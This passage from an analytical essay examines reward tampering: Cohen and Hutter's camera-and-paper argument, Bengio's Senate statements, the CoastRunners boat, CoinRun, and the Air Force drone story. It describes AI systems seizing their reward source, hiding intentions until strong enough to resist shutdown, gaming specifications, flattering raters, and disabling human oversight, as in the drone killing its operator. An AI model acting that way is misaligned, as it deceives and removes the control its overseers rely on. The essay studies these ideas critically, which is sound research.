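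Even so, the committee included an "existential challenge" among the twelve challenges it wanted the government to address, and there it quoted another of Cohen's comparisons. He had described an imaginary button on Mars that is labelled "geopolitical dominance" but kills everyone when pressed, and argued that countries would not race to reach it if they all understood what it did. This comparison requires no theory of what AI wants, only the claim that certain machines would be deadly to build. The committee also noted disagreement about whether such risks were realistic.

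### The box, the camera and the sheet of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne made the argument behind the treat cupboard comparison in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (AI Magazine, 2022). Cohen and Hutter wrote a shorter account for general readers, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation.

The argument starts with a magic box, which no real designer has, that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so the designers can't repeat the Parisians' mistake with the steak. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent doesn't know in advance how the world works, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward and then choose the actions that will bring the most.

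After a while, the agent has a long record of rewards and at least two explanations for them. One is that its reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the *distal* model because the box is further from the agent. The other, the *proximal* model, is that its reward equals the number the camera records. The two numbers have always matched so far, so the agent's record fits both models equally well.

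The agent can find out which model is right by putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the paper has a 1 written on it. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The camera picks up the number on the paper and the agent receives 1, so the agent drops the distal model. From then on it tries to maximise the number the camera sees, regardless of how good the world is.

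A host of the podcast suggested, as a fix, that the designers could hold up sheets of paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal for this, such as a button. The proximal model would then become slightly longer: the reward is whatever the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button. He thought that with enough such complications the agent might stop considering the proximal model at all, and said he would like people to study whether this could work.

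Cohen and Hutter argue that an agent with a sheet of paper taped over its camera would always want more energy to protect its reward, though it may seem harmless because it has what it wants. A person could remove the paper, or an asteroid could destroy the camera. A plan that cuts the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million scores higher, and the agent's calculation includes no penalty for using energy. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would want all the usable energy on Earth "to secure a fortress around its camera", which would leave people none to grow food.

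### Six assumptions

The paper's conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out early on what earns points in each game.
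2. The agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so it understands when information is worth its cost. Cohen has designed an agent, in theory, for which this assumption fails. It expects the worst outcome that its evidence makes plausible, and so it avoids doing anything very new.
3. The agent does not start out with a strong bias in favour of the distal model. Cohen thinks a chess program would have one, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler idea than a planet with a computer on it that keeps the score.
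4. Testing the two models costs little compared with what the agent stands to gain. This fails if the agent cares only about its next few rewards.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of possible actions, some course of action would probably let it take over the world. It might be possible to prevent this by sealing the agent in a room with its human operator and having it care only about rewards that arrive before the door opens.
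6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible. Here the opponent is humanity.

Some invented numbers show how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the box always displays 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it must give up one step's reward to run a test. If the proximal model is right, the agent can hold up a 1 afterwards and gain an extra 0.4 on each of the remaining 999 steps. If it considers the two models equally likely, its expected gain from the test is 0.5 × 0.4 × 999, or about 200, compared with the 0.6 it gives up. An agent with only two steps left would give up the same 0.6 for an expected gain of 0.2, so it shouldn't run the test.

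Now give the agent its 1,000 steps back, but make it think like the chess program and put the chance of the proximal model at one in a million. The test is then worth about 0.0004, and again the agent should leave the paper alone. But with ten billion steps ahead of it, the same agent could expect to gain about 4,000. A bias towards the distal model therefore protects people only if it is strong enough for the length of time over which the agent plans, and if the agent has no cheap way to run a test. (A chess program, which can do nothing except move pieces, would find it very hard to run one.)

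The argument is persuasive for an agent that satisfies all six assumptions. It also relies on an unlisted assumption, which is part of how Cohen and Hutter describe reinforcement learning, that the agent picks its actions to maximise reward. They are describing a planner that compares predicted totals of reward, so their system aims at reward by definition. They argue that such a system, if it is capable enough, will come to aim at the number that reaches it, even when its designers have chosen a perfect measure of what they want.

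Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which he thinks implies that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. His objection is fair for the box and the camera, but the dog in Paris was a case of careless specification that the Parisians could have fixed at no cost.

### Do language models meet the assumptions?

Current language models meet some of the assumptions fairly well. They meet much of the first assumption because they can form good hypotheses about how somebody will grade their work. They at least partly meet the second because they often run tests before choosing what to do next when they write software. The fifth is plausible for a model that can run programs and use the internet, because it has a very wide range of actions. Nobody knows, though, whether any series of those actions would be enough to take over the world. Models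 do not yet meet the sixth, since their developers can still switch them off and retrain them.

There are reasons for and against the third. Cohen argues that once a system has to know about computers and cameras to do its job, it takes little extra effort to consider that its reward comes from one of them. Language models learn about computers, and about reinforcement learning itself, from their training text. But they also get their tasks in words. A request to fix a bug already gives a model a simple and usually correct idea of what it should do, so it doesn't need to infer this from a numerical reward.

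The fourth assumption fails for an ordinary chatbot because it receives no reward once training is over, so it could never learn what holding up a sheet of paper had earned. During training, the reward usually depends on a single task, so a model has little to gain from a test whose benefits come months later. Cohen acknowledged in the interview that ChatGPT's users cannot enter rewards as they go. He described its training as a mixture, in which the model predicts what a human would write while also trying to increase its expected reward. By that description, ChatGPT falls somewhere between the imitators he exempted at the hearing and the planners he wanted to regulate.

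The paper does not show that today's chatbots will seize their reward. Its argument could apply to future systems if developers build them to keep learning from reward during projects that last months. Cohen expects developers to face pressure to build such systems, because he thinks agents that can't see their reward after training will be of limited use for some purposes. But a model can often find out what people want by reading their instructions, so that pressure is weaker than he suggests.

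### Bengio's two statements to the Senate

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, submitted written statements to the US Senate in July and December 2023. In each, he gave a different explanation of how AI could go wrong.

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (July 2023), Bengio compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. One party can't list every circumstance that might arise, so the other can follow the letter of the contract while ignoring its spirit. He thought any lawmaker would recognise this from watching citizens and companies do the same with laws. He added that a misaligned AI might understand what its designers had meant and still not correct its behaviour.

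This comparison is about how hard it is to put a goal into words, and it doesn't involve treats. In Bengio's version, the contract contains the goal and the AI pursues what the contract says, although a reader could still look for the AI's equivalent of the money that leads a real contractor to exploit loopholes. Bengio also explained loss of control in terms of a goal the AI has been given, saying that an AI might conclude it can't achieve that goal if somebody turns it off.

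In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a Senate forum on AI risk in December, Bengio (2023) gave three reasons why AI systems could end up with harmful goals. The third was that nobody knows how to state human moral judgements formally, so developers penalise bad behaviour and reward good behaviour instead, and they can't verify which goals this puts into the system. Bengio called it a "distinct possibility" that an advanced system would adopt "reward as a goal in itself" and take control from its operators to reward itself. He added that, according to theoretical results, "it happens if an AI trained with rewards is capable enough".

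The theory doesn't support the large step from a possibility to "it happens." Bengio's statement links to the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (he also thanks Cohen for feedback) and to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The 2019 paper uses causal diagrams to identify where an agent could gain reward by interfering. In one hypothetical case, an agent is supposed to learn which of two things to collect, diamonds or rocks, but it can earn more by rewriting its reward function and avoiding correction. The analysis starts with an agent that "seeks to maximize reward" and concludes that it "may have an incentive" to tamper. The paper also describes designs that remove this incentive.

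Cohen and his co-authors assume more than that the AI is "capable enough". Cohen expects their argument to fail for a brilliant chess program, even though it is an AI trained with rewards, and for an agent that cares only about the next few rewards. His pessimistic agent is an attempt to build something both advanced and safe. A more accurate version of Bengio's sentence would say that theory predicts this outcome for a highly capable AI that plans far ahead to maximise reward, can test where its reward comes from and can seize control of the source. That version is harder to fit into a statement, but senators could have learned from it which systems to worry about.

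Bengio's main recommendation doesn't depend on the sentence. He wanted developers to show that a potentially catastrophic system would be safe before they fully trained and deployed it, as drug companies must for a new drug. He remarked that nobody can verify which goals training produces, and that is reason enough for this requirement, whether or not reward is one of those goals.

### "Is that really going to happen without trying?"

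Bengio made a similar case in a talk, and Alex Turner objected that training a network with reward doesn't by itself make the network value reward. Cohen replied to the general form of this objection in the Hear This Idea interview, when a host brought up Turner's and Ringer's essays and asked him whether it was a mistake to picture AI as a dog that loves treats.

Cohen first suggested avoiding the word "reward". An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to observe something, such as the score, to learn what counts as success. It has to treat that observation as evidence about its goal, and anything it can observe exists in the physical world, where the agent can interfere with it. He gave a similar example of a chatbot whose user sometimes says "perfect, that's great". The chatbot might come to aim at hearing those words, then discover that it can control what its microphone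 picks up.

His other reply was about skill. If a system is going to get far more reward than any person could, he asked, "is that really going to happen without trying?"

The video games show that a very general agent must be able to pursue a score when the score is its only clue to the task, but not that it will pursue the score when it already knows the task. A person who plays an unfamiliar arcade game for points all afternoon need not try to maximise a number at work the next day. The argument from skill has the same weakness, since a program can collect a great deal of reward by trying hard to win at chess, without pursuing the reward itself.

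Cohen partly accepts this. He says that describing a program as believing that reward comes from winning at chess means the same thing as saying that the program just wants to win. On that reading, much of his disagreement with Turner is about the third assumption, which concerns whether training leaves a capable system with a strong bias towards the task its designers had in mind or open to the idea that the reward number itself is the goal. Cohen thinks that a strong bias would amount to closed-mindedness, and that closed-minded agents will be less capable.

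He gives the same answer about goal misgeneralisation like that in CoinRun, which he sees as a failure to test hypotheses. A better agent would try one possibility, see whether it was rewarded and adjust. But the agent would again need to see its reward, and he concedes that the agents in some of these experiments probably couldn't.

The hosts also raised evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and yet produced people who mostly don't think about how many they have. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and works only on what really happens. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, whereas a training program with a good model of the world could generate such situations and train the agent on them in advance. If he is right, better training methods will produce systems that are more interested in reward than people are in their genetic fitness.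 The prediction is about future training, but researchers can look for signs of it in current models.

### From the argument to proposed rules

Cohen and Hutter had already suggested in The Conversation that governments could perhaps outlaw agents that use a lot of computing power to make long-range plans in settings where people are present. They also warned armed forces that such an agent would make a poor weapon, because a weapon has to be controllable as well as destructive.

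In 2024, Cohen and Bengio developed the idea with Noam Kolt, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*. They proposed that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argued that an AI whose objective is to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove humans from the process if they might withhold the reward. But the proposal covers long-term planners in general, because an agent with some other long-term goal could also have reason to remove people who might interfere. A legislator could therefore support the rule without believing that AI systems want reward.

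They rejected the alternative of testing each system and banning those that misbehave, because tests were unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. Cohen had told the MPs the same thing when Metcalfe asked about checking that a system behaves predictably. A system clever enough to know that tampering would get it shut down will behave well until it can succeed. This may be right, but it also means that good behaviour is only weak evidence against the theory, so the theory depends heavily on its assumptions about what the system wants.

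Bengio and colleagues describe the waiting strategy in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where the bear is now a grizzly and the treat is a fish. Once the bear realises that it can simply take the fish, it has no need to do what the trainer wants. Similarly, an AI that could change the memory location holding its reward might conclude that doing so was all it needed to perform perfectly for ever. It would first have to hide its intentions and gather enough power to stop people from switching it off. The "mere possibility" of tampering one day would give it a reason to deceive people now.

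The paper correctly limits this reasoning to "a smart reward-motivated agent". But the same section starts with a much broader claim, that a trained reinforcement learning agent keeps trying to maximise the rewards its training leads it to anticipate, even if none ever come. This would answer the objection that chatbots receive no reward after training. The claim fairly describes a planner with a learned value function, but it isn't true of every agent trained by reinforcement learning, because an agent can keep doing what training reinforced without anticipating anything.

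The paper proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Two years earlier, Cohen had told Crouch that he was not worried about systems that only predict.

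## The boat-race agent and its high score

Cohen and Bengio were warning legislators about future systems. People who write about AI safety often cite a boat in a video game as an example of something that has already happened. Unlike the Air Force drone in a later story, the program that steered the boat was real, and its engineers used the game's score as the reward.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described the boat-race agent in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for completing the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race well enough, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems.

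The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

A boat can score higher by circling than by racing. Suppose a good player hits 20 targets in two minutes, while a boat circling the lagoon hits three every 15 seconds. The circling boat hits 24 in the same two minutes. Whenever the agent happens to perform part of this routine, the update makes those actions more likely, and catching fire counts against them only if it loses points. This is specification gaming, like the simulated bicycle that circled its goal.

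DeepMind (2020) retold the story without referring to what the boat wanted. In its account, points for hitting blocks along the track were a *shaping reward*, an extra reward given on the way to the real objective, and they "changed the optimal policy" to going in circles. Designers can avoid this with a "potential-based" shaping reward, which adds reward for a change in position and subtracts the same amount for changing back. A boat that returns to where it started then gains no net shaping reward, leaving aside any discount for delay.

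### "Willing to keep setting itself on fire"

By October 2025, Clark and Amodei had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Clark told the story again in a speech at a conference in Berkeley, published in his newsletter as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He said the boat would keep circling, and was "willing to keep setting itself on fire", to reach its goal of a high score.

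In the 2016 account, the agent reached its score "despite" catching fire. In the speech, the boat set itself on fire "so it could run over the high score barrel again". This turned the fire from a mishap into a harm that the boat accepted for the sake of its score. "Willing" also implies that the boat objected to burning. A person on board would object, but the agent could learn to avoid fire only if fire lowered its score.

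The 2016 post already used some language of this kind. Clark and Amodei wrote that a badly specified reward encourages an agent to subvert its environment by "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals", and they hoped to specify goals that AI agents couldn't misinterpret. But the boat's agent had been trained only on a score and had no statement of its goal to misinterpret.

OpenAI's staff were inconsistent about this even within a month. The boat experiment used a software platform for training agents on games and websites, which the company had announced about two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the announcement, says that agents twitch randomly through millions of trials and learn to "repeat actions that happen to lead to rewarding outcomes". This describes the update well and mentions no goal. Around the same time, Clark told game developers in *Building Better AI with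 Kongregate Games* that an agent in a car game "is able to figure out it can gain points" by hitting red cars and avoiding purple ones.

### What was the boat after?

The agent may have aimed at the score, and hit the targets because they raised it. It may have aimed at the targets, and would have gone on hitting them if they had been worthless. Or it may have aimed at nothing, and simply turned the wheel in ways that had scored well when the screen looked like that. These explanations make different predictions about experiments that somebody could run on the trained agent:

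| What the agent had learned | The targets stop giving points | Someone moves the targets |
|---|---|---|
| To aim at the score | It tries something else, if it can tell that the points have stopped. | It goes after them. |
| To aim at the targets | It keeps hitting them. | It goes after them. |
| Habits that had scored well | It keeps circling. | It may keep circling where they used to be. |

OpenAI reported no experiment of this kind. In the actual game, the targets always gave points and reappeared in the lagoon, so all three agents would have driven the same circle. The agent's accurate timing suggests that the network was responding to what was on the screen, because a fixed sequence of moves would probably have mistimed the targets after a few collisions. But a network can respond to a target without wanting to hit it, much as a thermostat responds to a cold room.

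The 20 percent doesn't help either. All three explanations predict a high score, since training selected for one.

### Where the score enters an Atari agent

Clark and Amodei did not name the algorithm that trained the boat. DeepMind's Atari agent is a better documented case of training on a game score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven games from the Atari 2600, a home console. Two years later Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, extended the work to 49 games, training a separate network on each. The method works roughly like this:

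1. The network receives the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each possible action it outputs a number, which is its estimate of the reward still to come if the agent takes that action.
2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one.
3. The training program stores the images, the action, the resulting change in score and the next images.
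4. The program later picks stored moments at random. For each it calculates a target, which is the reward plus 0.99 times the highest estimate for the next images. It then adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimate closer to that target.

Suppose an action earned a reward of 1, and the highest estimate for the next images is 2. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2, or 2.98. If the network had estimated 2.5, the update raises that estimate. The training program carries out the third and fourth steps, which use the score. The agent can play using only the first two steps.

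Even in training, the program counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1, because the scale of scores varies widely between games. A gain of 200 points therefore trained the network exactly as a gain of 10 did, and Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that this could hurt the agent's performance. The network learned to estimate something closer to the number of times it would score than to the high score.

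The researchers had each finished agent play its game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time, with the normal scoring restored. At this stage, they used the points only to measure how well each agent played.

This agent comes closer to seeking reward than the policy with two weights, because it picks actions by comparing estimates of reward. In an example from Pong, the estimate for pressing "down" falls to −0.9 when going down would lose the point. In this limited sense, the agent chooses an action for the reward it should bring. But the estimates stop changing when training stops. If someone then removed the scoring from Pong, the same picture would still produce an estimate of −0.9, and the agent would keep returning the ball for no points.

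Popular accounts make it sound as if the agent watches its score. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) lists the "game score" among the agent's inputs, which is true of the whole learning system, including the training program. *Learning to Play* (2026) goes further and wrongly states that "the neural network only processed the pixels and the game score". The network's only input was the images.

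Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy told non-technical readers that the Atari player learns to choose its inputs "in order to maximize the game score". He then imagined a more capable system that alters its own reward sensor to report the maximum, a scenario similar to Cohen's comparison with a dog and a treat cupboard. The essay *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* quotes this passage and objects to the leap from an Atari player to a machine that can outwit humanity. Karnofsky also makes a smaller leap, from a system that training has fitted to a score to one that would look for new ways of getting it.

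### The score on the screen

Arcade games usually show the score on the screen, so the score may still be part of the input to a network that receives only images. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues cropped the picture to roughly the playing area, but in the later version they shrank the whole frame.

The boat's agent may well have seen its score too, because Universe sent agents the pixels of the screen. For games that displayed a score, a separate image-recognition network read the digits and sent the result through another channel as the reward. The reward was therefore the network's reading of the score, whether or not it was correct. OpenAI later admitted in *Retro Contest* that Universe had often been unreliable because it relied on reading the screen.

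Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested how a displayed score affects an agent's play in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They used heat maps to show which parts of the picture most affected the network's output, and the score was often as prominent on these maps as the player's character. They then changed the displayed score by freezing it, making it count down from 3,000, or repeatedly replacing it with zero or a random number. The agent earned fewer points, typically because it died early.

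So the agent was using the score, but perhaps only to tell how far the game had got. Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves lead to the same situations. An agent could therefore learn to turn left at 150 points without having a higher score as a goal.

The tests also cast doubt on a well-known story about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Kumaran and Hassabis had described the Atari agent's habit of digging a tunnel through the wall as "surprisingly far-sighted". Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways in tests of their own agent. If that agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, its heat maps should have followed the tunnel, but they did not do so consistently. The heat maps measure what affected the network's output, not where the agent then hit the ball, but the result still shows how easily a viewer can read too general an aim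 into good play.

An agent can come to depend on a display that has nothing to do with its reward. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that played Sonic the Hedgehog and earned reward for moving horizontally through the level. The agents relied heavily on the scoreboard and timer in the corner. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target reward in training. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the agents did about 10 percent better on new levels. One type of network improved from 1,052 to 1,141 and another from 1,130 to 1,250.

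If somebody showed that the boat's network had been watching the score, then, we still wouldn't know that it was trying to raise it.

### Moving the coin

An experiment can reveal more if it separates the reward from the things that used to accompany it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in the CoinRun experiment that Ringer discussed. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles.

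In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Someone who watched a few successful runs could easily have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin.

The training method used two parts, an *actor* that picks the actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor sent the agent straight through the wall all 114 times the agent reached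 it.

This makes it harder to argue that the agent wanted reward and expected to find it on the right. The part of the system built to predict reward rated one spot highest, and the agent ran past it. The experiment can't rule out that the actor had expectations of its own, but a simpler explanation is that the agent had learned to keep going right.

Another of their agents behaved more like a boat that had learned to pursue targets for their own sake. It earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

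Langosco and colleagues describe agents as having goals, and they define what they mean. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be if it came from a range of goal-pursuing agents, and how probable it would be if it came from a range of arbitrary rules for reacting to the surroundings. They call the behaviour goal-directed if the first probability is higher. On a small grid, an agent that went to where its goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised a route, and wandered when it started somewhere else, the probability was 0.07.

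The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unworkable in large, complex environments. It also covers only the goals they listed, which in this case were squares on the grid. A walker that wants to reach a square takes the same path as one that wants the reward for reaching it, so the method could not have distinguished a boat that wanted points from one that wanted targets.

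Varying the training could prevent much of the problem. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level. The reward for the coin had not changed, but going right no longer always earned it.

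The CoastRunners boat behaved oddly but scored well, because its designers had chosen a poor reward. In CoinRun, the reward was exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent behaved oddly and scored badly. When a capable agent runs past its reward, that is some evidence that it wasn't after reward. The boat's behavior doesn't provide this evidence, because it earned a high score.

### Does the lesson need the boat to want anything?

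Clark could fairly reply that his lesson still holds. OpenAI wanted the boat to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting targets. The agent went round in circles, whether it loved points, targets or nothing. Clark quotes Amodei as saying, when he first saw the boat, that it "explains the safety problem", and it does explain a large part of it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives this reply a mathematical basis. It cites the boat and examines when a designer can safely train on a substitute for the true reward. A substitute is "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise the expected substitute reward while lowering the expected true one. The CoastRunners score fails this test because, in the invented example, switching from racing to circling raises the number of targets from 20 to 24 but loses the race. The paper proves that if the agent may use any policy, including randomised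 ones, nearly every substitute fails, with only trivial exceptions such as a reward that never varies. Roughly, an agent that can mix its actions in any proportion can shift its behaviour slightly in any direction, so unless the two rewards always rise and fall together, some shift will raise one and lower the other.

The proof is about policies and their scores, so it applies equally to an agent with no aims. It doesn't show that training will produce the harmful shift, though the boat example shows that it sometimes does. The result is less pessimistic when the agent can choose from only a limited set of policies.

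The remedies that Clark and Amodei suggested in 2016 don't depend on the boat's motives either. An agent could learn by imitating human players, most of whom would try to finish. People could rate its performance, and very little feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or it could train on many racing games and infer that finishing usually matters. They warned that the agent might also learn from those games that driving off the road matters little, if the penalty for it was small.

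The agent's motives matter for predicting what it would do next. If it aimed at the score, OpenAI also had to worry about the network that read the digits, because the agent might tamper with its reward if it found a way to make a 1 look like a 7. An agent that liked knocking over targets would also race badly, but it would have no reason to fool the network.

Clark says in a preamble to his speech that his fears and policy ideas don't depend on whether AI systems are self-aware, and he could have said the same about whether the boat had a goal. But he introduces the boat shortly after telling the audience that AI systems "develop more and more complicated goals" as they get smarter, so listeners are likely to take it as an early example of a machine with a goal of its own. The experiment is very weak evidence that the boat had such a goal, though it is good evidence that rewards can go wrong.

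He then asks whether there is any difference between the boat and a language model trying to optimise a confusing reward that correlates with being helpful, and answers that "there isn't". This is reasonable as a claim about the reward. Human ratings are a substitute for helpfulness, just as targets were a substitute for racing, and a model can earn high ratings by flattering people. That would be specification gaming, but it wouldn't show whether the model was seeking reward.

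As a claim about the trained systems, the comparison between the boat-race agent and a language model overlooks a large difference. The agent learned from pixels and points, and had no obvious way to form the idea of a high score as something to want. A language model has read about high scores, graders and very probably the boat-race agent.

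## The Air Force drone that was said to lose points

In May 2023, a US Air Force colonel described a drone that had killed its operator because the operator made it lose points. News organisations around the world reported this as a simulated test that the Air Force had run. Within about a day of the first headlines, the Air Force denied running any such test. The colonel then said he had been describing a thought experiment.

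### From a conference talk to a correction

Colonel Tucker Hamilton was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He had worked on a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter to stop it from hitting the ground, and was now testing F-16s that could fly themselves. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London on 23 and 24 May, he warned against relying too much on AI.

Robinson and Bridgewater covered Hamilton's talk in a few paragraphs near the end of *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a long write-up that the Society published on 26 May. They headed that part "AI – is Skynet here already?", after the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They quoted Hamilton as saying that "we" were training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator deciding whether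 it could strike. Sometimes the operator said no, "but it got its points by killing that threat", so the drone killed the operator. After the trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send it orders.

The story got little attention for five days. According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI*, people began posting screenshots on social media on 31 May, often without mentioning that the killing was simulated, and news organisations picked up the story the next day. The Guardian (2023) reported that the drone had "decided to 'kill' its operator" in a virtual test. Vice first published *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* without quotation marks around "Kills" in the headline. It added them at 8:37 that evening, then revised the article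 shortly after midnight because the Air Force had denied the story, and again at 7:30 a.m. because Hamilton had withdrawn it.

Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, reported that Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said the service had "not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that Hamilton's comments were likely "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". The Society amended its write-up on 2 June. Hamilton now said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody needed to run it to see the outcome was plausible.

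Stefanek's explanation doesn't fit well with Hamilton's. More context would not make "we were training it in simulation" describe a thought experiment, and an anecdote is usually about something that happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) noted that outsiders couldn't check every simulation the Air Force might have run, but that no evidence for the story remained once its source had withdrawn it. Full Fact had no details of where the thought experiment came from.

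Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), he said he had assumed from the start that Hamilton was describing a BOGGSAT, military slang for "a bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table".

### What the drone was supposed to want

Hamilton's words support two possible motives for the drone. He first explained the killing by saying that the drone got its points from destroying threats, and then said that the operator was "keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The points might be the objective, or they might only be how the trainers had given the drone an objective. Robinson and Bridgewater chose the second reading in their summary, writing that the operator's refusals interfered with the drone's "higher mission" of killing missile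 sites.

People who retold the story also differed on why the drone attacked its operators. In a video that PolitiFact fact-checked (Tuquero, 2023, *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*), the YouTuber Philip DeFranco said the drone killed them because "the AI knew that it got points if it destroyed threats". Hamilton had said only that it got points, and DeFranco added that it knew this. Sandboxx, in an article meant to correct the record, described the operator as standing between the drone and "a high score". In Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue*, the drone decided that removing its operator would be "more efficient" than waiting for approval, which makes it sound impatient. A tweet that Full Fact quoted didn't mention points or give a motive for the attacks on the operators, but said that the drone then attacked communication towers "so humans couldn't tell it to stop".

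If the trainers in the story awarded points for destroyed missile sites and the drone found a way to destroy more of them, it outwitted the people who chose the points by doing what the training scored. Demarest's summary, that the drone "outwitted its artificial intelligence training", therefore gets the story backwards.

### Ten threats and four vetoes

Some invented numbers show why the story is so persuasive. Suppose a mission has ten threats worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes strikes on four of them. A drone that obeys earns 60 points. If it kills the operator at the start and then destroys all ten threats, it earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers that to 50, so obeying becomes the better choice. But the drone can still earn 100 if it destroys the communication tower instead, because that also stops the vetoes.

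The penalty is large enough here only because it exceeds the 40 points the drone loses from the four vetoes. If the operator vetoed six threats, obeying would earn 40 points and killing the operator would earn 50 after the penalty. The trainers could raise the penalty and add another for destroying the tower, but they would still have to think of everything else that might interrupt a veto.

A better rule would award points only for strikes that the operator has explicitly approved. The drone would then earn nothing by killing the operator or destroying the tower at the start, and it would score best with a living operator and a working radio. However, it could still earn more by getting approval for bad targets, for instance by sending the operator misleading pictures.

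The original sums also depend on what a veto does to the weapon, which the story doesn't make clear. The table shows the points before any penalty:

| How the weapon works | Obey | Strike vetoed threats anyway | Kill the operator first | Destroy the tower first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A veto is only a message, and the drone can ignore it. | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A veto locks the weapon, but silence leaves it unlocked. | 60 | Impossible | 100 | 100 |
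| The weapon stays locked until the operator says yes. | 60 | Impossible | 0, if possible at all | 0, if possible at all |

If a veto is only a message, the drone can ignore it and has no need to attack anyone. In TweakTown's garbled version of Hamilton's account, *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, the drone does this first, destroying missile sites it had been told to leave alone. Ignoring a veto is simpler than killing the operator, so a drone in training would probably discover it sooner.

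If the drone needs the operator's approval for every strike, killing the operator would not help it. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave "the final go/no go", which sounds like this arrangement. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* raised this problem and asked whether the drone had somehow been able to rewrite its own limits. It also asked why an attack on friendly forces would only lose the drone points, when engineers could have made such attacks impossible, for example by restricting where it could operate.

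Only in the second arrangement does the drone gain more by killing its operator than by disobeying. Even then, the operator has to fail to veto the strike on themselves. An engineer could build such a system by mistake, but Hamilton's audience couldn't have known that the story depended on this arrangement.

### Two ways to arrive at the tower

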